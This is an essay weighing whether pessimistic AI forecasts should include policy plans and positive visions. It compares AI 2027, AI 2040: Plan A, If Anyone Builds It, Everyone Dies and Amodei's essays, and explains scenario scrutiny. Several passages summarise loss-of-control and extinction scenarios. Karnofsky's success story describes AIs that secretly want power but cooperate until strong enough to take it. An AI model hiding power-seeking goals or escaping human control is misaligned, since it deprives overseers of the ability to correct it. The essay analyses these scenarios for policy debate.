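# Whether pessimistic AI forecasts should come with policy recommendations

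## How AI 2027 led to a recommended plan

AI forecasting tries to predict what AI systems will be able to do, how soon, and how that will affect everyone else. Some forecasters expect AI development to go badly. Their main worry is superintelligence, meaning AI that is better than the best humans at every task and also faster and cheaper. They fear that companies will build it before anyone solves the alignment problem, which is how to give such a system goals that people can live with. A forecaster who believes this can publish the warning alone or add what governments and companies should do about it, and perhaps also describe what the world would look like if they got it right.

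In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, released *AI 2027*, a story of the next few years that ends badly, and told readers that the story was not a recommendation. In July 2026 the group released *AI 2040: Plan A*, which it introduced as "a recommendation, not a prediction".

### Terms

A forecast is a statement of what its author expects to happen, with an explicit or implied probability. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, gave one in *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2026. His median date for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028, so he thought it about as likely to come before then as after. A conditional forecast is a statement of what its author expects if a particular action or event occurs. Kokotajlo gave one in the same interview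 when he put the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if governments carried out Plan A.

A scenario is a dated, step-by-step account of one possible future, which its author may expect, want, or neither. *AI 2027* presents a scenario as a forecast, and *AI 2040* presents one as advice. The British government's science office, GO-Science, wrote *AI Scenarios 2030* as a set of futures for officials to test their policies against, and says they "are not predictions".

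Even when a scenario is meant as a forecast, every detail that makes it more concrete also makes the whole less probable. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, gave an example in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). The story had to give its AIs specific goals, so the team made itself choose a set, though Lifland recalled thinking that choice was only 10% or 20% likely to be right.

A policy recommendation is a statement of what a named actor should do, such as that the US Congress should set up a committee on advanced AI. A positive vision describes a future worth aiming for, with or without the steps that lead to it. *AI 2040* contains such a vision in its account of 2036 and 2037, when only 8% of Americans still have jobs and every citizen receives a dividend that more than covers their needs.

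### The forecast of April 2025

The group's method goes back to a 2021 blog post, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in which Kokotajlo described how he expected AI to develop over the next five years. He had meant to continue the story to AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people in all areas) but "chickened out", as he put it in an introduction that Manuel, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, reposted there. Its predictions held up well. More than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo anticipated training runs costing $100 million and sweeping American controls on chip exports. The blogger Scott Alexander praised the post highly in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* but also listed misses. Kokotajlo had expected the chip controls in mid-2024, but they came in late 2022, and he had expected AI to win at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, which also happened in 2022.

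Kokotajlo wrote the sequel, *AI 2027* (2025), with Alexander and three others: Lifland, a forecaster with a strong competitive record; Thomas Larsen, who had founded the Center for AI Policy; and Romeo Dean, a Harvard student. *AI 2027* predicted that superhuman AI would change the world more within a decade than the Industrial Revolution had. The team wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped it and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants play the governments and companies involved, and on comments from more than 100 people.

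AI 2027 follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that uses its own AI systems to speed up its research. This leads to an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI very rapidly by doing the research themselves. Chinese spies steal one of the models. By the critical point in 2027, OpenBrain's latest system has made its research fifty times faster, but the company cannot tell whether the system is aligned. Its Chinese competitor is two months behind, so OpenBrain has to choose between continuing, which may mean losing control of its AI, and stopping, which means giving up its lead.

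AI 2027 has two endings. In the "race" ending, humanity loses control in 2027 and is extinct by 2030. The team finished that one first, then added the "slowdown" ending because, the AI Futures Project explains, it also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. Even so, neither ending was a future the authors wanted. 80,000 Hours sums up the pair as human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power, and Alexander has described them in much the same way.

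*AI 2027* states that it "is not a recommendation or exhortation" and that its goal is "predictive accuracy". A footnote, which a commenter quotes in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, adds that some people mix prediction with recommendation in the hope of creating a self-fulfilling prophecy. The footnote denies that *AI 2027* does this and expresses the hope that what it depicts will not come to pass.

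The separation was less clean than this suggests. On the same page the authors hoped to start a conversation about "how to steer toward positive futures" and offered prizes for the best alternative scenarios. The choice of year is a bigger problem for the separation, because one reason for it had nothing to do with accuracy. Lifland wrote two months later that the team had depicted AGI in 2027 because the date was plausible and because society was not acting with nearly enough urgency. In November 2025 the group added a note to the website, to prevent misunderstandings, that 2027 had been its most likely single year and that its median dates were somewhat later. Lifland's own median was around 2032, with a 15–20% chance of AGI by 2027. From the start, the team wanted to change what people did, but this does not make the scenario dishonest, since a most likely year is legitimate to depict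 and a footnote disclosed the medians.

### Fifteen months of drafting

On 28 June 2025, Lifland published the AI Futures Project's *What you can do about AI 2027*, answering a question that readers of a story ending in extinction tend to ask. Most of the post advised individuals to learn about the subject, consider a career in policy or technical research, give money, talk to friends, and avoid extreme or uncooperative acts however urgent things seem. Lifland had little detailed advice yet for governments and AI companies, and promised more in the group's next project. In the meantime, he described a world that could cope with an intelligence explosion. In it, governments have spent tens of billions of dollars on preparation. Companies publish detailed arguments for why their systems will not cause a catastrophe, and hold back when those arguments are weak. Logging and monitoring make it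 practically impossible for a chief executive or a president to seize power with AI. The United States and China coordinate, using inspectors and devices on the chips to check that both keep their word. The post outlined this positive vision but did not explain how to reach it.

On 28 October 2025, the AI Futures Project announced that it would recommend a plan. The announcement came in *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, a post by Joshua Turner and Kokotajlo. They called *AI 2027* a descriptive forecast and wrote that "our next big project will be prescriptive". It would be a scenario of how the US government should act as AI research takes off, with a "policy playbook" containing the arguments for each measure. They chose a story over a plain policy paper partly to test their own proposals by writing out a plausible future in which the government adopts them, a practice they named scenario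 scrutiny.

Concrete recommendations came before the scenario. In December 2025, the group's blog published *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post by Nick Marsh, who had worked closely with the team. The views were his own, though he reported that most of the group's staff tentatively agreed. He kept his list short because he thought many policies that look good at first have confusing effects when traced through. He wanted the US government to understand what the AI companies were building and to prepare for coordination with its adversaries.

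For the former, he proposed a joint select committee of Congress, lasting perhaps two years, that could subpoena the heads of AI companies and hear confidential evidence. For the latter, he proposed a registry of where AI chips are and who owns them. He also proposed a method for refitting data centres so that they can run existing models but not train new ones, which would let a government halt training without cutting off the companies' income. He declined to take a side on export controls, perhaps the best-known American AI policy, and noted that opinions within the group varied.

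The name "Plan A" also appears in Marsh's post. The team had labeled strategies A to D, from an international agreement to slow down (A) to an unrestrained race between private companies (D). Marsh thought A was by far the best and, as things stood, the least likely. He told critics who wanted a bigger target to wait "a couple of months" for the group's "positive vision for AGI".

In April 2026, Kokotajlo (2026) wrote in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that the team was still working mostly on its next big scenario. That scenario, Plan A, appeared in the week after 4 July. The *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum lists six authors: Larsen, Dean, Brendan Halstead, Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Kokotajlo. Four of them had written *AI 2027* with Alexander, who is not listed this time. He wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that he had contributed less text and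 also wanted the freedom to discuss the plan in his own way.

### What Plan A proposes

The Planned Obsolescence post *Total research transparency would be nice* describes Plan A as, at its most basic, an arms control deal. The story begins in a world much like that of *AI 2027*, heading towards an intelligence explosion. In 2028 or 2029, an American president proposes to China that the two countries regulate AI jointly. According to Astral Codex Ten's summary, China agrees because it shares many of the same fears and because it is losing the race and would be better off with an enforced tie. Since neither country trusts the other, they take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, track down an estimated 98.5% of the existing ones, and put them in data centres that both sides' auditors can inspect. AI then advances up to a limit that the two governments raise together. In the mid-2030s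 they pause at systems about as capable as the best human experts and set those systems to work on alignment under heavy guard. In the scenario, superintelligence comes in 2040, instead of 2030 as it would have without the deal. The plan allows the pause to continue if alignment is still unsolved in 2040.

Kokotajlo reduces the deal to four principles. The first is to buy time by prohibiting intelligence explosions, so that research moves at something closer to its historical pace. The second is transparency about research. Companies publish how they train their models, "everything but the model weights" (the numbers that make up a trained model), as he told Axios' *First look*, while customers' conversations stay private. The third is wide diffusion, so that several companies in several countries reach a similar level and nobody holds a monopoly. He expects this to follow largely from the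 first two. The fourth is reversibility. Chips pile up while the deal holds, so if it collapsed, the race would resume faster than before. Each country must therefore be able to destroy the computing power the other has added since signing, either through kill switches or because the new data centres are abroad, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada.

Despite the "slowdown", the economy in the scenario grows by about 85% a year by 2032–33, and governments then cap growth at one doubling a year. Kokotajlo expects the period to be bewildering to live through.

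The label "a recommendation, not a prediction" is also not quite accurate. Alexander explains that the authors wrote by the rule that America makes only good choices while everyone else behaves naturally, which includes trying to thwart America when that benefits them. By the definitions above, the president's offer to China is therefore a policy recommendation, and China's acceptance is a conditional forecast. A reader can agree that the offer would be wise but doubt that it would work. The authors put the chance of Plan A, or something like it, at only 5–20%.

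### Two questions

Whether forecasters should recommend policies is a separate question from whether they should describe success, and the group has published each without the other. Marsh recommended a committee and a chip registry but didn't describe life after superintelligence. Lifland's June 2025 post did describe it, with hardly any policy.

Kokotajlo told Axios that "it's still good to recommend what would actually be good", even to an audience that will probably not listen. People who have spent years studying how AI might go wrong presumably know something about which remedies would fail. But a forecaster who promotes a policy has a motive to skew the forecast, and readers who dislike the policy have an excuse to dismiss the forecast. The 2025 footnote suggests that the team anticipated at least part of this problem.

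Alexander argues for describing what success would look like because a government cannot regulate or react sensibly unless it knows what it is aiming for, and hardly anyone can now say what AI going well would look like. He offers Plan A as a minimum standard, so a politician with a different proposal should be able to show that it leads somewhere at least as good. But describing success also gives readers more to disbelieve. The authors moved their account of how humanity might divide up the galaxies, including the type of auction, from the main text to an epilogue and a supplement because they worried that policymakers in Washington would find it too strange.

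## Arguments for and against a positive vision

Most works on advanced AI do not combine a warning, a policy recommendation and a positive vision.

### Four works compared

*AI 2027* is a warning, even though humanity survives in its "slowdown" ending. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, likens that ending to a Hail Mary pass, the desperate long throw of American football. In his reading, *AI 2027* made things turn out well there to show that survival was possible in theory. He adds that a strong criticism of *AI 2027* was that it offered no practical path forward.

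In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute warn that building superintelligence would kill everyone, and propose an international treaty to halt work towards it and monitor advanced chips. They explain what governments should forbid, but say very little about what life would be like afterwards.

In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, mostly set the risks aside and described what powerful AI could do for health, mental illness, poverty, government and work if things went well. He thought biology might make 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years. The essay mainly presents a vision, but its section on government also proposes a policy in which democracies would form a coalition, limit their adversaries' access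 to chips, and offer other countries a share of the benefits for joining.

*AI 2040: Plan A* combines a pessimistic forecast, a policy recommendation and a positive vision. Scott Alexander's summary in Astral Codex Ten starts with a world on course for either extinction or permanent rule by a technological oligarchy. The paper recommends a deal with China, and its chapters on the 2030s supply most of the positive vision. According to Mowshowitz, its authors also considered how the plan could go wrong, for instance if China cheated aggressively or officials approved flawed safety cases.

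| Work | Warning | Policy recommendation | Positive vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | Yes, in both endings | No | No |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Yes | Yes, an international halt | Very little |
| *Machines of Loving Grace* | Brief | Some, on democracies and chips | Yes |
| *AI 2040: Plan A* | Yes | Yes, a US–China deal | Yes |

A reader can accept one part of a work and reject another. Soares, whom Mowshowitz quotes, called Plan A "the best concrete vision of a positive future" he had seen anyone spell out, but he doubted that it would work as written. He preferred Plan S, a complete shutdown of AI development.

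### Knowing what to aim for

Alexander argues for a positive vision in Astral Codex Ten. He says that people now propose a little more regulation, a little less, or reacting to events as they come, but that none of them can say where their approach ends up. He asks what it would take to tell our children honestly that we rose to the occasion, and he thinks it is a problem if nothing comes to mind.

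To guide regulation, a positive vision needs much less detail than Plan A supplies. Aviation regulators can do much of their work with the goal that planes should not crash. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising Kokotajlo's interview with 80,000 Hours, say in one sentence that Plan A's slower decade is meant to solve alignment, spread the benefits of AI, and keep unprecedented power out of a few hands. An official could judge many bills against those three purposes.

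A fuller picture becomes useful when goals conflict, as they do over how long to pause AI. If avoiding an AI catastrophe were the only goal, the pause could last as long as alignment takes, but Alexander thinks waiting has drawbacks. Arms control deals decay over time, and the last nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia expired in 2026. AI might also help to prevent nuclear war and engineered pandemics, or reverse the fall in birth rates. Longer delays for alignment work lower the risk from AI but raise the risk from everything else, so at some point further delay does more harm than good. Alexander expects that point to come after decades rather than centuries. Judging when it comes requires some idea of AI's benefits, but a list of them is enough.

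Alexander also argues that slower progress can still bring abundance. *AI 2027* had left him close to despair, because it made an uncontrolled intelligence explosion look likely and he regards blocking technology as historically one of the worst bets a society can make. Plan A seemed to offer a way out, because even its slowed progress is faster than most optimists hope for. The economist Tyler Cowen might hope for double-digit growth in the 2030s, whereas Plan A offers triple-digit growth, and Alexander offers a cure for cancer by 2035, whereas the investor Marc Andreessen might want one by 2050. Kokotajlo similarly told Semafor, "We're not exactly de-growthers," and said that anyone who wants the growth has to avoid the risks that come with it.

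This works only for people who already expect AI to transform the economy. Someone who expects AI to be a useful but ordinary technology will think the plan postpones modest benefits for no reason, and Alexander concedes that in such a world he is "wrong about everything". In a comment that Mowshowitz reproduces, Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, says he has no idea which world he lives in. He would side with Plan A's detractors if he were confident that AI was a normal technology, and would be closer to the plan's authors if he were confident that superintelligence was coming in 2030.

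Mowshowitz finds the growth figures too optimistic, though not crazy, and thinks the plan doesn't depend on them. That seems right, since a deal to prevent an intelligence explosion would be no less necessary if the economy grew at 10% instead of 85%. The prospect of abundance therefore removes one objection to slowing down but doesn't justify the deal. It matters mainly to people who accept the danger and fear stagnation.

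### Imagining how things could go well

Holden Karnofsky co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the foundation Open Philanthropy. In 80,000 Hours' 2023 interview *How AI could take over the world*, he gave a more modest reason for writing about success. He had published three stories in which AI development ends well and one in which it ends in catastrophe, but he did not expect any of them to come true. He finds specifics easier to think about, so he makes up a story, looks for general points in it, and checks whether he still believes them after setting the story aside. He compares this to studying one concrete object in mathematics before going on to the general principle.

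In almost every good story, nobody with bad intentions steals the weights of a powerful model, which showed him how important information security is. The good stories also needed a way to stop dangerous AI systems, because building safe ones doesn't prevent others from building dangerous ones. The most promising method he had heard of was to test systems for dangerous abilities and have governments act on the results.

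The third success story, *Success without dignity*, relies mostly on luck. Developers train AIs of roughly human ability by rewarding good work. These AIs either learn to do what their trainers meant, or they want power but cooperate because they are too weak to take it. Companies then use huge numbers of them for alignment research and get the equivalent of thousands of years of work within months. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that there was "a lot to hate" about this step, since it leaves the hardest problem until everything is moving fastest, but that it could work. The AIs also help people identify dangerous systems and persuade others of the danger. In the end, dangerous AIs still exist, but safe ones outnumber them, much as law-abiding people outnumber criminals today.

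The story matters because it affects what people think is worth trying. People who think humanity is doomed by default, and can survive only by getting ten hard things right, will tend to favour desperate gambles. If luck might be enough, small improvements are worth making, such as giving AIs more accurate feedback in training or making a model harder to steal. Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, wondered whether everyone should act as if this more hopeful view were true, since their actions would make little difference otherwise. Karnofsky found that "a little bit suspicious". He agreed with Yudkowsky that people should act in the world they think they are in, and he defended the story as a real possibility.

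A weakness of this method is that a theme may recur because the same person keeps inventing the stories, not because the world works that way. Karnofsky said that he took the substance from several technical experts, including Paul Christiano and Carl Shulman, which reduces this concern somewhat. He also mentioned that he is married to Anthropic's president, which is relevant because his other two success stories depend on one or two actors, such as a leading AI lab, doing a great job.

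He thinks that dealing with problems as they arise is usually the right approach. He told 80,000 Hours that the case for writing stories in advance rests on the possibility that AI will move much faster than anyone expects. His reasoning doesn't call for a utopia. *Success without dignity* ends in a world much like the present one, but with many AIs and faster science, which he calls "a fine ending, potentially".

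### Hope as a motive

Amodei gave a different reason in *Machines of Loving Grace*. He wrote that fear motivates people but isn't enough, and that they also need hope. To put their quarrels aside, they need to be fighting for an outcome that leaves everyone better off. Fisher tells a short story about a good near future for much the same reason in *Liberty by Design*, a work on how AI could strengthen constitutional checks on power, but accepts that any real one will turn out differently. A later section covers experiments that test whether hope moves people more than fear.

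If the argument is right, it supports a more detailed vision than Alexander's or Karnofsky's, because few people will rally behind a list of criteria. But detail often puts readers off. Karnofsky observed in *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly* that people hardly discuss potential utopias any more and pay far more attention to dystopias. His *Visualizing Utopia* gives three reasons why descriptions of utopia fail. They sound dull because they contain no conflict. They sound homogeneous because describing particular lifestyles and daily activities seems to prescribe them for everyone, which comes across as totalitarian. They also sound alien, and many people are uncomfortable with anything too unlike the present.

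A writer describing a utopia can avoid sounding totalitarian by emphasising that everyone will choose for themselves, but then readers have nothing to picture. The LessWrong post *icely's Shortform* recounts this trade-off and Karnofsky's way around it, which is to start from today's world and add a limited set of specific changes. More radical utopias are further from the present on the same spectrum.

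Plan A covers much of that spectrum. In its account of the early 2030s, there are still elections, countries and companies, along with new cures for diseases and a payment to every citizen. By 2035, the payment is $1.6 million a year for each person, which is harder to picture. By the epilogue, humanity is dividing up galaxies. The motivational argument is strongest for the early part, where readers can still imagine themselves and their families.

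A vision that takes hours to read can help a small number of officials and researchers to think, but the public will mostly encounter a headline about slowing down. Mowshowitz expected most people to reduce Plan A to about five points, of which the first was to slow AI down and the last was that the world would still change very fast. Axios, which reported on the plan first, called it a "new warning" in its headline. In an exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces, the economist Maxwell Tabarrok objected that nobody should make big sacrifices without "an extremely clear vision of the risks and solutions". Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the plan, asked Tabarrok whether he had read the scenario.

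### Amodei's reasons for saying little about benefits

Amodei opened *Machines of Loving Grace* by explaining why he and Anthropic had mostly talked about risks until then. He gave four reasons.

One of his reasons for focusing on risks was that he thought people's choices could greatly change them, while market forces would deliver most of AI's benefits anyway. This is a good reason not to write another list of diseases that AI may cure. It has less force against the political parts of Plan A, because no market will produce a citizen's dividend or a treaty with China.

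He also worried that an AI company praising AI would sound like a propagandist, or like someone trying to distract from the dangers. The AI Futures Project doesn't sell AI, but it does promote a policy. Séb Krier, who works on AGI policy at Google DeepMind, objected that it isn't hard to design a scenario that quietly favours a particular outcome. He added that such scenarios blend description, prediction and advice into one story, and that their detail can make them seem more coherent than they are. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* cites Eisenhower's remark that plans are worthless but planning is everything, and says that Plan A would obviously never happen exactly as written. This is a fair defence of planning, but it doesn't address Krier's concern, because a plan can mislead its readers even if writing it taught its authors a lot.

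Richard Ngo, who had helped critique drafts of Plan A, had a related complaint. He called the scenario an optimistic forecast and found it hard to tell which parts were goals and which were included for realism. Mowshowitz reports that many readers had the same difficulty. Larsen directed Ngo to a supplement that separates the two.

Amodei's third reason was a dislike of grandiosity. He distrusted people who talked about the world after AGI as though they were prophets leading their followers to salvation. The fourth was that such talk tends to sound like science fiction, with uploaded minds and space travel. He thought the tone made people take the subject less seriously and brought in a narrow subculture's assumptions about which futures are desirable, though he didn't claim that these things were impossible.

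Mowshowitz argues that Plan A's details sound like science fiction because they are serious attempts to predict a very strange decade. In *Plan A by AI 2040*, a sympathetic reviewer on LessWrong described the narrative as "halfway between a science fiction story and a proposed treaty" and suspected it was too tame. The reviewer thought that, like most science fiction, it probably describes a world more relatable than the one people will get.

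Plan A seems to reflect the same concern about tone. Alexander says its discussion of galaxies was moved to an epilogue with Washington in mind, though he stressed that his post was his own opinion and not an official statement. He also mentioned that someone had warned him against calling the citizen's dividend a "UBI", or universal basic income. These are sensible edits for a document that asks Congress and the White House for something. They also suggest that the main argument didn't depend much on the cosmic material, since the deal, the inspections and the pause still make sense without it.

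### A reason to hurry

A vision of abundance can make the dangerous technology more attractive. Soares expects that humans and AIs working together on alignment will probably settle on wrong answers. In remarks that Mowshowitz quotes, Soares says the honest conclusion may be that nobody should build superintelligence with anything like modern methods, and he doubts that people would listen and stop. A story in which they continue and everything turns out well could make them even less likely to listen.

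Plan A gives a partial answer by having the cures and the dividend come in the mid-2030s, from AIs about as capable as the best human experts, so people do not have to build superintelligence to get them. Alexander says that the 2040 date is there for the narrative, and that the AIs should have until 2100 if they need that long to be sure. But the date is hard to overlook because the website is called *AI 2040*. Ngo suggested removing all the dates so that readers would concentrate on the details. Mowshowitz disagreed, arguing that critics would then have mocked the scenario for having no dates.

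This objection applies more strongly to *Machines of Loving Grace*. Its author runs a company that builds AI, and the essay doesn't propose pausing development, so it gives readers who find its promises appealing no reason to wait for them.

### More to disagree about

Each added detail also gives somebody a reason to reject the whole scenario. Kyle Corbitt, one of the readers in Mowshowitz's collection, found the technology plausible but couldn't imagine Canadian voters letting China build thousands of data centres in their country. Others objected to the growth rates, the restrictions on chips, or the pace, which some thought far too slow and others still too fast. Mowshowitz takes it as a sign in the scenario's favour that many of the complaints came from opposite sides. That is weak evidence, because a bad plan can also attract criticism from both sides.

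The damage depends on which details the plan needs. The plan could do without the Canadian data centres if America had another way to destroy computing power that China had added, but it would be harder to do without China's agreement.

The most serious objections concern values. Readers on the Alignment Forum say that in the epilogue, everybody receives a ticket worth about a ten-billionth of the reachable universe and can sell it. Commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement there, one reader thought it unwise to give large parts of the universe to religious fundamentalists and other fanatics. The same reader doubted that people who did not care about their share would sell, since there might not be enough money on Earth to buy many of them out. Another reader worried about lock-in, because believers could tell sufficiently good AI assistants to keep them faithful forever. The practice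 might then spread as people competed to show their loyalty.

A defender answered that the scenario bans slavery and torture, and that "live and let live" had worked better than most other arrangements between religions. He saw the alternative as an all-out war of ideas, with everyone hoping the winner would be better than a liberal society. Critics asked why nobody was discussing coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's idea that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. The defender was sympathetic, but he thought Plan A needed something that an ordinary intelligent reader could recognise as fair from one paragraph, and he knew of no such paragraph for extrapolated volition.

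A co-author of Plan A replied in the same thread that, in practice, humanity should mostly leave these questions to AIs that had become wise enough to answer them. Plan A included the tickets only to show what a concrete solution might look like. The difficulty then becomes making AIs that wise, which the co-author agreed might be very hard and wished Plan A had covered more carefully.

Leaving the subject out would not have been neutral either, because whoever controls the most powerful AI would then decide the matter. Stating only a goal, such as that no person or government should decide alone, could cover most of what the authors care about. It would provoke much less argument than a system of tickets and auctions, but it would be less useful to anyone who wanted to know whether the goal could work.

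### Dangers with remedies attached

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei described a civilisation that had overcome the risks of AI. His later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, was about how to overcome them. The AI Futures Project published its warning first and its positive vision later.

The essay discusses five dangers and defences against each. AI systems may act against their makers' wishes, and Amodei's remedies include training them on a written constitution, studying their inner workings, and passing laws that make companies disclose what they find. Terrorists may use AI to make biological weapons, so he wants companies to block such requests and governments to require firms that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders. To prevent governments or companies from using AI to seize power, he would have democracies deny advanced chips to China and ban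 certain uses of AI at home, such as mass surveillance. For job losses, he suggests better data, philanthropy and eventually higher taxes on the rich. He offers the least on the fifth danger, the side effects of very rapid change, such as people losing their sense of purpose.

In that essay he rejected the central recommendation of Plan A and of Yudkowsky and Soares. He thought it was unrealistic to stop AI or even slow it substantially, because if one company or country held back, others would continue. He believed chip controls could give democracies a lead of a few years, some of which they could spend on safety.

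Pairing each danger with its own remedies avoids several of Plan A's problems. A senator can support screening DNA orders and dislike the taxes, and neither opinion depends on a story about 2035. But Amodei did not work out what would happen if governments adopted all of his remedies at once, or how China would respond to losing its supply of chips.

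## Testing a policy by writing out the future it leads to

The AI Futures Project works out a policy's consequences through scenario scrutiny, its practice of writing out a future in which a government adopts the policy.

### How the method works

The writer first states the policy clearly enough that a particular government or company could carry it out. The writer also needs a forecast of what would happen without the policy, which for this group is something like *AI 2027*. The writer then introduces the policy at some date in that forecast and continues the story from there, with every government, company and political faction acting in its own interests. Usually some part of the story turns out not to make sense, such as a country keeping a promise it would gain by breaking, or relying on a device that nobody has built. The writer then changes the policy and goes through the story again.

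The AI Futures Project's post of October 2025 describes an example from drafting Plan A. The team wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before either had a "superhuman coder", an AI that outperforms the best human programmers. While writing that part, they realised that a robust agreement would be much harder without ways for each country to check on the other, and that much of the technology for this did not exist. They added a crash programme to develop it, "Operation Warp Speed for Verification", earlier in the story. The change also affected what they wanted governments to do now. Someone arguing for a treaty in the abstract could easily have listed verification as a requirement without noticing that work on the technology had to begin years before anyone signed.

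Scott Alexander estimates in Astral Codex Ten that the programme's technology would take one or two years to get ready. The programme also looks affordable. According to 80,000 Hours, the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1–1% to the price of each new data centre.

In the October post, Turner and Kokotajlo also tried the method on policies they think would fail. One is retraining, which governments offered workers in earlier waves of automation. If AI can do all office work, the people it replaces have to find manual jobs, or jobs where customers want a human. Whoever writes the scenario then has to show that there are enough of these jobs, and that AI researchers won't soon automate the manual ones. Another policy is beating China to AGI. They quote the essayist Gwern, who asked what America would do with a one-year lead while China raced to catch up. It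 could sabotage Chinese projects, threaten air strikes, sell China the technology, or just enjoy the economic growth, but people who want to win the race rarely say which.

Turner and Kokotajlo's least convincing example is liability law, which would make AI companies pay for the harm they cause. They place it in *AI 2027* at the point where OpenBrain must choose between losing control of its AI and losing its lead, and find that it doesn't help. But a supporter of liability may be worried about criminals misusing AI, and courts would still exist to award damages in that case. Turner and Kokotajlo accept this and agree that liability could be a useful part of a larger package. They think the method works best on "grand plan" proposals.

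To find unrealistic behaviour, the AI Futures Project team asks whether the world in the story is in equilibrium, meaning that every actor is already doing what serves it best, given what the others are doing. A reader of the project's blog objected that this makes little sense with Donald Trump in office, since his tariffs and export controls seem to follow his moods more than any national interest. A team member replied that the question was only a sanity check. A plan is weaker if it works only when a major actor ignores its incentives, but the writer can still argue that this actor probably will.

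Other people can use the method without writing a whole scenario. In the AI Futures Project's discussion thread on Plan A, a critic wanted governments to restrict advanced AI knowledge to researchers with security clearances, and to station Chinese officials in American laboratories and Americans in Chinese ones. Another participant asked what would happen when those researchers discovered a very efficient way to build superintelligence. Both governments would know about it, and either could use it in secret. The critic answered that human extinction would still very probably follow within three years, and that the restrictions were meant to delay the discovery. The exchange showed that the proposal was a way to delay superintelligence, without a plan for what would happen afterward.

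Turner and Kokotajlo compare a plausible story in which a policy works to the blueprint and cost estimates that a builder submits when bidding for a contract. A client can reasonably turn away builders who don't have a blueprint, but should not hire every builder who sends one. Similarly, Turner and Kokotajlo do not claim that a plausible story is enough to make a policy good.

### Five options for an American president

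In *AI 2040*, AI dominates the 2028 presidential election, and the winner adopts one of five strategies in 2029. The strategies, as Mowshowitz lists them, differ mainly in how they create time for safety work.

| Option | What the US government does | Where the time comes from |
|---|---|---|
| D, race | Lets companies race to superintelligence | There is almost none |
| C, burn the lead | Spends some of America's lead over China on safety | The lead, which is two months in *AI 2027* |
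| B, fight China | Also sabotages rival projects | A lead that sabotage has lengthened |
| A, verified slowdown | Agrees on limits with China and checks that both keep to them | The deal, for about ten years |
| S, shut down | Stops development altogether | The ban, for as long as it lasts |

Options B, C and D do not need China's consent, which makes them easier to start, but the authors think they leave too little time. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* says that under the other plans companies would have at most a few months to try out ways of aligning their AIs before having to trust them. Thomas Larsen, one of the authors, told Axios that he wanted the same development to take "maybe a decade or so". A shutdown could allow even more time, but the authors expect such an agreement to be unstable and hard to win support for.

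They are less sure about that last comparison than the name "Plan A" suggests. One of them wrote in the AI Futures Project's thread that Plan S was a serious proposal and might even be better. The same author said that the short scenarios for the other options got less detail and that some ended without a definite outcome. So the team tested its preferred plan much more thoroughly than the alternatives. This is understandable, given that Plan A alone took a year, but the scenario therefore provides good evidence about Plan A's problems and much weaker evidence that Plan A is better than the others.

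The rule that America chooses well while everyone else follows their own interests also limits the test, which can show whether other countries would let a good American policy succeed but not whether Washington would adopt one. The rule is sensible for a document that advises Washington, since advice is only useful to someone who might take it. But it requires America to keep choosing well for more than a decade, through several elections.

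Alexander offers a partial explanation for this good behaviour in Astral Codex Ten. He says the authors expect voters, politicians and journalists to consult AI forecasters, which would show convincingly which policies would go well and which would end in disaster. He calls this their "excuse" for the political will in the story. It might work, but the country would then need trustworthy AI advisers to decide well whether it can trust AI.

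A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement pointed out an option that nobody in the story takes. If AI is the main issue of an election and voters dislike the AI companies, a candidate could promise to take them over. The reader thought the government already had the legal powers to do this and would hardly leave something as dangerous as superintelligence in private hands. Asking the equilibrium question should have raised this possibility, because a takeover might serve a president's interests very well, but the rule about America allowed the project to leave it out.

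### The chips that inspectors miss

The deal with China depends on knowing where the world's AI chips are. New ones are relatively easy to control, because only a few companies design them and few factories can make them. Most existing chips are in data centres the size of small cities, which use as much electricity as a power plant produces. Inspectors would trace the others through the sales records of companies such as Nvidia, the leading American designer, and TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer. The AI Futures Project estimates that they would find 98.5%.

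How much computing power China could keep hidden depends on how the remaining 1.5% is distributed. In *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* (2026), Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, gives the plan's pre-deal shares of the world's computing power as 80% for the United States, 8% for China and 12% for other countries. Out of every 1,000 units, America has 800 and China has 80. If inspectors miss 1.5% of each country's stock, China keeps 1.2 units hidden and America keeps 12. If they miss 1.5% of the world's stock and all of it is in China, China keeps 15 units hidden, which is almost a fifth of what it had and more than twelve times as much as in the first case.

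Alexander first describes the figure as the share of all existing chips that inspectors can find, and later as the share of China's chips that America can be confident about. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, because a country that planned to cheat would try to have more than its share of the missing chips.

The authors assume that China cheats and trains the most dangerous military AI it can on its hidden chips. They calculate that it would then need somewhat more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion and a decisive advantage over everyone else. A slowdown that begins in about 2030 should therefore achieve its purpose by about 2040. In the scenario, the two countries at that point give AIs they have come to trust the final say over nuclear weapons and similar dangers, so that a cheating government can do less harm.

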